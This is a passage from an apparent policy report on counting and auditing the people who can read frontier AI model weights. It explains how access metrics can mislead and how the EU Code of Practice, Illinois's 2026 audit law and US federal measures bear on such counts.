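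Additions and removals matter even when they cancel out. Suppose 15 new people join the list each quarter and 15 leave it. The count stays at 120, but 180 different people have had access by the end of a year. Anyone who took a copy keeps it after losing access, so the developer should also report how many people had access at any time in the past year.

The time it takes to remove access is easy to misreport. Suppose five people moved to jobs that don't involve the weights. Four lost their access after 2, 3, 5 and 6 days, while Hanna still has hers after 365 days. If the company averages only completed removals, it gets four days. When somebody removes her access, the average rises to 76 days, so the metric gets worse even though the company has fixed its longest-running case. It is better to report the median time for completed removals alongside the number of open cases and the age of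 the oldest.

The time to removal should run from the date in the staff records, because measuring from a manager's removal request leaves out cases like Hanna's, where nobody filed one.

Readers with no recorded use are good candidates for removal, but all the people who reach the weights only through research jobs may look idle, because the storage log records the job's workload identity, not the researcher who submitted it. The analyst has to match jobs to researchers using the cluster's records of who ran each job. The number of idle readers may also fall because the company removed some of them, or because some started opening files after hearing that idle people lose access, which leaves the group the same size.

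In the example, the number of people needed to obtain a copy is one both before and after the cut. It will stay at one until the company closes every route that lets someone act alone, so the company can make a lot of progress without changing this number. It is therefore useful to also track how many people can obtain a copy alone.

Requiring two people to copy the weights can reduce the risk far more than shortening the list of readers. The earlier calculation assumed that an adversary has an independent 0.5 percent chance each year of recruiting any given person. If 40 people can each copy the weights alone, the adversary has an 18 percent chance of recruiting at least one of them. If 30 of them can only request a copy and the other ten can only approve requests, the adversary needs someone from each group, and its chance falls to about 0.7 percent. But the analyst has to count people,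 not accounts. Five of the developer's readers have two accounts each, and if one account can approve a request made from the other, its owner can still copy the weights alone.

### Does eligible access count as shrinking?

The developer could argue that moving ten people from standing to eligible access made the weights safer. A thief who steals one of their logins at a random moment has about a 0.3 percent chance (6 hours out of 2,160) of finding the access active. Otherwise the thief has to activate it, which may require the owner's phone, and the attempt leaves a log entry that someone can investigate. RAND also recommends that nobody have persistent access at its third security level. If a metric counted eligible people the same as people with standing access, companies would have little reason to make the change.

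However, the same people can still take the weights. A bribed employee can activate the access, pass the login check with her own phone, and give a reason that sounds normal. Copying a 1,000-gigabyte model takes about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, so a six-hour activation is much longer than she needs. A thief can also wait for the account's owner to activate the access.

The second argument is stronger for this question. The change reduces standing access, which is worth reporting, but the group of weight readers hasn't shrunk if all 120 people can still obtain a copy. Reporting that standing readers fell from 100 to 90 while total readers stayed at 120 credits the company for the change without implying that ten people lost the ability to read the weights.

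How much the change reduces risk depends mainly on the approval step. If the ten can activate access themselves, the change barely hinders a dishonest employee among them. If a second person has to approve each activation, and nobody can skip that step, none of the ten can obtain a copy alone. The number of people who can do so then falls from 120 to 110, assuming the original 20 eligible engineers can activate access without approval. The company should check that approvers read the requests, for example by occasionally submitting one that gives no good reason.

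### Figures that prove little

A drop in the share of unused permissions is almost no evidence that fewer people can read the weights, even when the analyst counts only permissions on the weights. Suppose each of the 100 standing readers has ten such permissions, including those to list, overwrite and delete files, but uses only the one to read them. If the company removes the other nine from everyone, the number of permissions falls from 1,000 to 100 and the unused share falls from 90 percent to zero, but all 100 people can still copy the weights.

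The unused share of permissions can also rise while the group shrinks. Suppose 100 people each hold one read permission and 60 of them use it, so 40 percent of the permissions are unused. The company then gives 20 of the active readers a research tool that lets them do their work but not copy the weights, and withdraws their read permission. Eighty people can now read the weights and 40 of them do, so the unused share has risen to 50 percent. A manager whose bonus depended on that share would have had an incentive not to make the change.

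A falling percentage of staff with access can mislead too, because the company may simply have hired more people who don't have it.

Spending and staffing figures measure effort, but they don't show whether fewer people can read the weights. In August 2026, a senior OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one person cited in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. A move like this could even increase the number of people with access, if those engineers need it to work on the systems that hold the weights.

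### How an outsider could check the numbers

An auditor who receives only two totals of weight readers from the developer can't tell a real reduction from a change in the counting rule. She needs the full list behind the first total, and the developer has to save that list before anyone starts removing access. The NSA lost its baseline, so nobody could verify the reduction it claimed.

The developer can withhold the list at the start and still prove later that it hasn't changed. It computes a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string that changes if anyone edits even one letter, and gives the hash to the auditor. A year later, the auditor opens the saved list at the company's office, computes the hash again and compares the two. The developer should add a long random number to the file before computing the first hash. Otherwise, someone who had the hash and could guess most of the names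 might test versions of the list until one matched. A matching hash shows only that the list is unchanged, so the auditor still has to check whether it was complete.

She also needs a written counting rule that lists the models it covers. Suppose 25 of the 120 people can read only last year's model. If the company decides that this model is no longer at the frontier, the count drops to 95 although nobody has lost access. A new model can cause a similarly misleading drop. If only 30 people can read it in its first week, a company that counts readers of its "best model" would report a 75 percent reduction. The auditor should apply the old rule to both dates, then report new and retired models separately.

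To test real access, the auditor can then pick some of the people the company claims to have removed, without announcing their names in advance, and watch each one try to open a harmless file with the same permissions as the weights. They have to try every route, including submitting a job and requesting activation, because a test of direct grants alone would miss the other routes and confirm the company's 58 percent figure.

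In the example, testing a few people would be enough to find the problem. Eighteen of the 28 people who lost direct grants still have standing access. If the auditor picks two of the 28 at random, she has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one of the 18. With five people, the chance is 99.7 percent. If she also tests eligible access, testing one person is enough, because all 28 can still reach the weights.

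Finding readers who are missing from the list is harder. Suppose 4,000 employees are not on the list, and 20 of them can read the weights. A random sample of 100 has only about a 40 percent chance of including any of the 20. The auditor is more likely to find them if she chooses people who are more likely to have access, such as cluster administrators, former members of the testing team and anyone who recently changed jobs. She can't use that sample to estimate the number of unlisted readers in the whole company, so she should also include some people chosen at random.

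She should get the names of people who left or changed jobs from the staff or payroll records instead of from the security team, which may have overlooked the same people when it compiled the list of readers. Each name on the list should match a current employee, a contractor with a current contract or a named worker at a provider. An entry that matches nobody may belong to someone who left. Hanna's entry would match an employee, but the staff records would show that she has worked in billing for a year.

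Finally, the auditor can compare the list with the logs. If someone read the weights last quarter and isn't on the list, either the list is wrong or the person had access for only part of the quarter. This check takes little time and can catch readers whose access route the analyst overlooked, but it can't find people who had access and never used it.

Even a thorough audit leaves some routes to the weights untested. Opening a test file doesn't show who could read the decrypted weights in a machine's memory, and a cloud provider may refuse to let the developer's auditor test its staff. For those routes, the auditor has to rely on documents and interviews, and should say so next to the total.

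### Publishing a headcount

Outsiders currently have little information for judging a developer's access controls when those controls are questioned. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. After the arrest, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) quoted researchers who argued that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. The allegations concern conversations and internal documents, so having fewer weight readers would not have prevented what prosecutors describe.

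Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told NDTV that employees had long worried about how widely information was available inside the company, and that anyone who could access its code could see the technical details of many projects. According to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*, OpenAI responded that its shared code repository doesn't contain model weights and that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. Both accounts may be accurate. Seeing code doesn't make someone a weight reader, although being able to change code that runs on the weights might. Outsiders would have learned more from a clearly defined count of weight readers than from either statement.

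A published count also lets people compare developers, and employees can dispute it much more easily than a vague promise to limit access. If a company claims 40 readers and an engineer knows that 200 people can submit unrestricted research jobs, she can report the discrepancy.

The main drawback of publishing the number of readers is that attackers see it too. An intelligence service might prefer to target a developer with 400 readers over one with 40, but it probably wouldn't learn much more than it could estimate from job titles and professional profiles. Publishing a breakdown by access route is more dangerous. Disclosing that three engineers at the developer's cloud provider can read the weights would point attackers towards a small team at another company. Disclosing that one person acting alone can obtain a copy would confirm that recruiting a single insider is enough.

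Frequent updates could also reveal too much. If the count suddenly rose from 120 to 150, a competitor might infer that a new model had entered testing. Publishing the count a quarter or two late would reduce this problem.

Ranges are a poor compromise. A developer that reports only whether it has 51 to 100 or 101 to 150 standing readers could cut the number from 100 to 51 without any visible change, or report an improvement after removing one of 101 readers.

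Publishing a dated total with its definition still seems worthwhile, as long as the total combines standing and eligible readers. The routes and the number of people who can act alone should go only to the auditor. A company with a very high total might reasonably want to reduce it before publishing, but it should save the existing list first.

### The EU Code of Practice

Neither the EU's code nor Illinois's new law requires developers to count their weight readers, and public accounts of this year's US federal measures don't mention such a requirement. But these rules do require or presuppose some of the records an analyst could use to calculate the number.

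The EU code helps developers of general-purpose AI models show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, and developers can show compliance in other ways. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists signatories including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta. It lists xAI as having signed only the safety and security chapter.

The security appendix applies to "unreleased" model parameters, meaning weights that the public can't download, even if the model is on sale through a website. According to the unofficial copy of the final text in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), signatories should authorize only people and software that need access to the parameters, enforce this with multi-factor login, and check it at least every six months. They should also limit how many people have access through interfaces without protections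 such as caps on output. Unlike RAND, the code doesn't set a maximum.

Two other provisions of the code come close to requiring a full list of readers. Signatories should keep a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores the parameters. They should also run background checks on employees and contractors who have read or write access or "might reasonably obtain" it. To decide whom to check, a company has to know who is eligible for access and who could grant it to themselves, as well as who is on the permission list.

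Even if a check every six months catches all surplus access, that access lasts three months longer than necessary on average. Hanna has kept hers for a year, so a signatory should have reviewed it about twice.

The check would reveal the false reduction if the reviewer asked whether each of the 67 people with research jobs needs unrestricted access to the weights, because that review would cover the 18 people who lost only their direct grants. A reviewer who looked only at the 20 remaining direct grants would miss them. The code doesn't require a comparison with the previous count.

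The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, could ask developers for these metrics. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to give the office a report on each model that describes all their security measures and how those measures meet the company's security goal. They also have to keep track of key decisions and processes so that they can show compliance on request. They must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, for example if the model hasn't changed. A developer could therefore change who has access to the weights without triggering a new report.

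The AI Office normally receives the report without redactions, so a developer could include its reader counts in it and leave them out of the public summary. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules, including by requesting information, since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models released before August 2025 must comply by August 2027.

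Outside security reviews are less certain. The code calls for regular independent reviews where a company's own expertise is inadequate, and signatories must include any available reviews in their report to the AI Office. A company that considers its own expertise adequate may have no outside review to include. Signatories can also replace a listed security measure with an alternative if they justify it.

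The code exempts a model from these protections if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. If a developer counted only the readers of models covered by the code, a competitor's open release could reduce the count even if nobody lost access.

### Illinois's audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the annual independent audits it requires start a year later, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden (2026). The audit requirement, which California and New York don't have, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

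From 2028, each of these developers must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the framework to cover the company's practices for securing unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". The law doesn't limit how many people can have access or require developers to report that number.

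The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with these requirements and assesses its internal controls. How much she would learn about weight readers therefore depends on what the developer promised. If the company commits in its framework to "appropriate access controls", an orderly approval process may satisfy her, even if the 18 people still have access. If it commits to reducing the number of standing and eligible readers under a published definition, she has to check whether the number fell. A cautious legal department might prefer the first wording because it is harder to violate.

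The developer must show the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it publishes. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and restrict note-taking, which is reasonable for a list of weight readers. It must also keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. If the auditor includes the count and its definition in that report, the developer has a baseline that it can't legally discard during that time.

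The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk or complies with its own framework. If the developer announced that it had cut access to its weights by 58 percent, the state attorney general could argue that this was misleading because all 120 people could still obtain a copy. The developer could reply that its statement about direct grants was accurate, made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, which is a defense under the law. Civil penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Levi and colleagues.

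The Illinois audit is the most likely of the outside rules to expose the false reduction if the framework contains a measurable commitment. Without one, the chance is much lower.

A theft of weights wouldn't necessarily have to be reported to the state. Unauthorized access to the weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, though the law also lists other kinds of incidents. The EU code is stricter. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including the theft of its weights, within five days of becoming aware of the model's involvement.

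### US federal measures in 2026

Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, directed US agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections including cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order's section on these models explicitly does not create a mandatory license.

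Ten days later the government went much further. An export control directive ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company had to disable both models for all customers to ensure compliance. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded that developers and their customers need to consider whether they have adequate controls for establishing users' nationality.

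A developer can't carry out such an order for its own staff unless it knows who has access and their nationalities. Suppose 30 of the 120 readers in the example are foreign nationals. If the company withdrew only their direct grants, some of them could still read the weights through research jobs, and the company would unknowingly violate the order. With an accurate list, it could close every route the same evening.

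The number of readers would then fall from 120 to 90, but this wouldn't show that the company had become better at removing access people don't need. The fall would result from the readers' citizenship, and it might reverse as soon as the government lifted the order. This is another reason to record why each person joined or left the list.

By August, officials had drafted the voluntary framework and shown it to several large developers, but they don't plan to publish it. According to sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), employees' access to the model would be limited during the 30-day review, the model would be stored in a high-security environment, and detailed logs would record who accessed it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interpreted the limit as applying to the developer's own staff.

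Limiting access requires a list of who has it, but the reported rules don't mention counting readers before and after. The logs also wouldn't show the false reduction in most cases, because they record who accessed the model, not who could. If none of the 18 people in the example opened the weights during those 30 days, the log would look the same as if the company had removed their access.

A temporary limit could also create a false reduction. Suppose the developer cuts its standing readers from 100 to 40 for the 30-day review and then restores everyone. A count on day 15 of the review shows a 60 percent fall, but exposure time over the 90-day quarter falls by only 20 percent, and a count on the quarter's last day shows 100 readers again.

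The secrecy makes it hard for anyone outside the government and the invited companies to judge the framework. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defense think tank written before the August meeting, contrasts the order's classified threshold for choosing models with the EU's published legal powers to request information and evaluate models. Because the EU code is also public, a researcher can see that it asks for a check every six months and ask a signatory how it carries out that check. If a developer claimed to comply with the unpublished framework, she might have no way to tell what that meant for the number of people who can read the weights.
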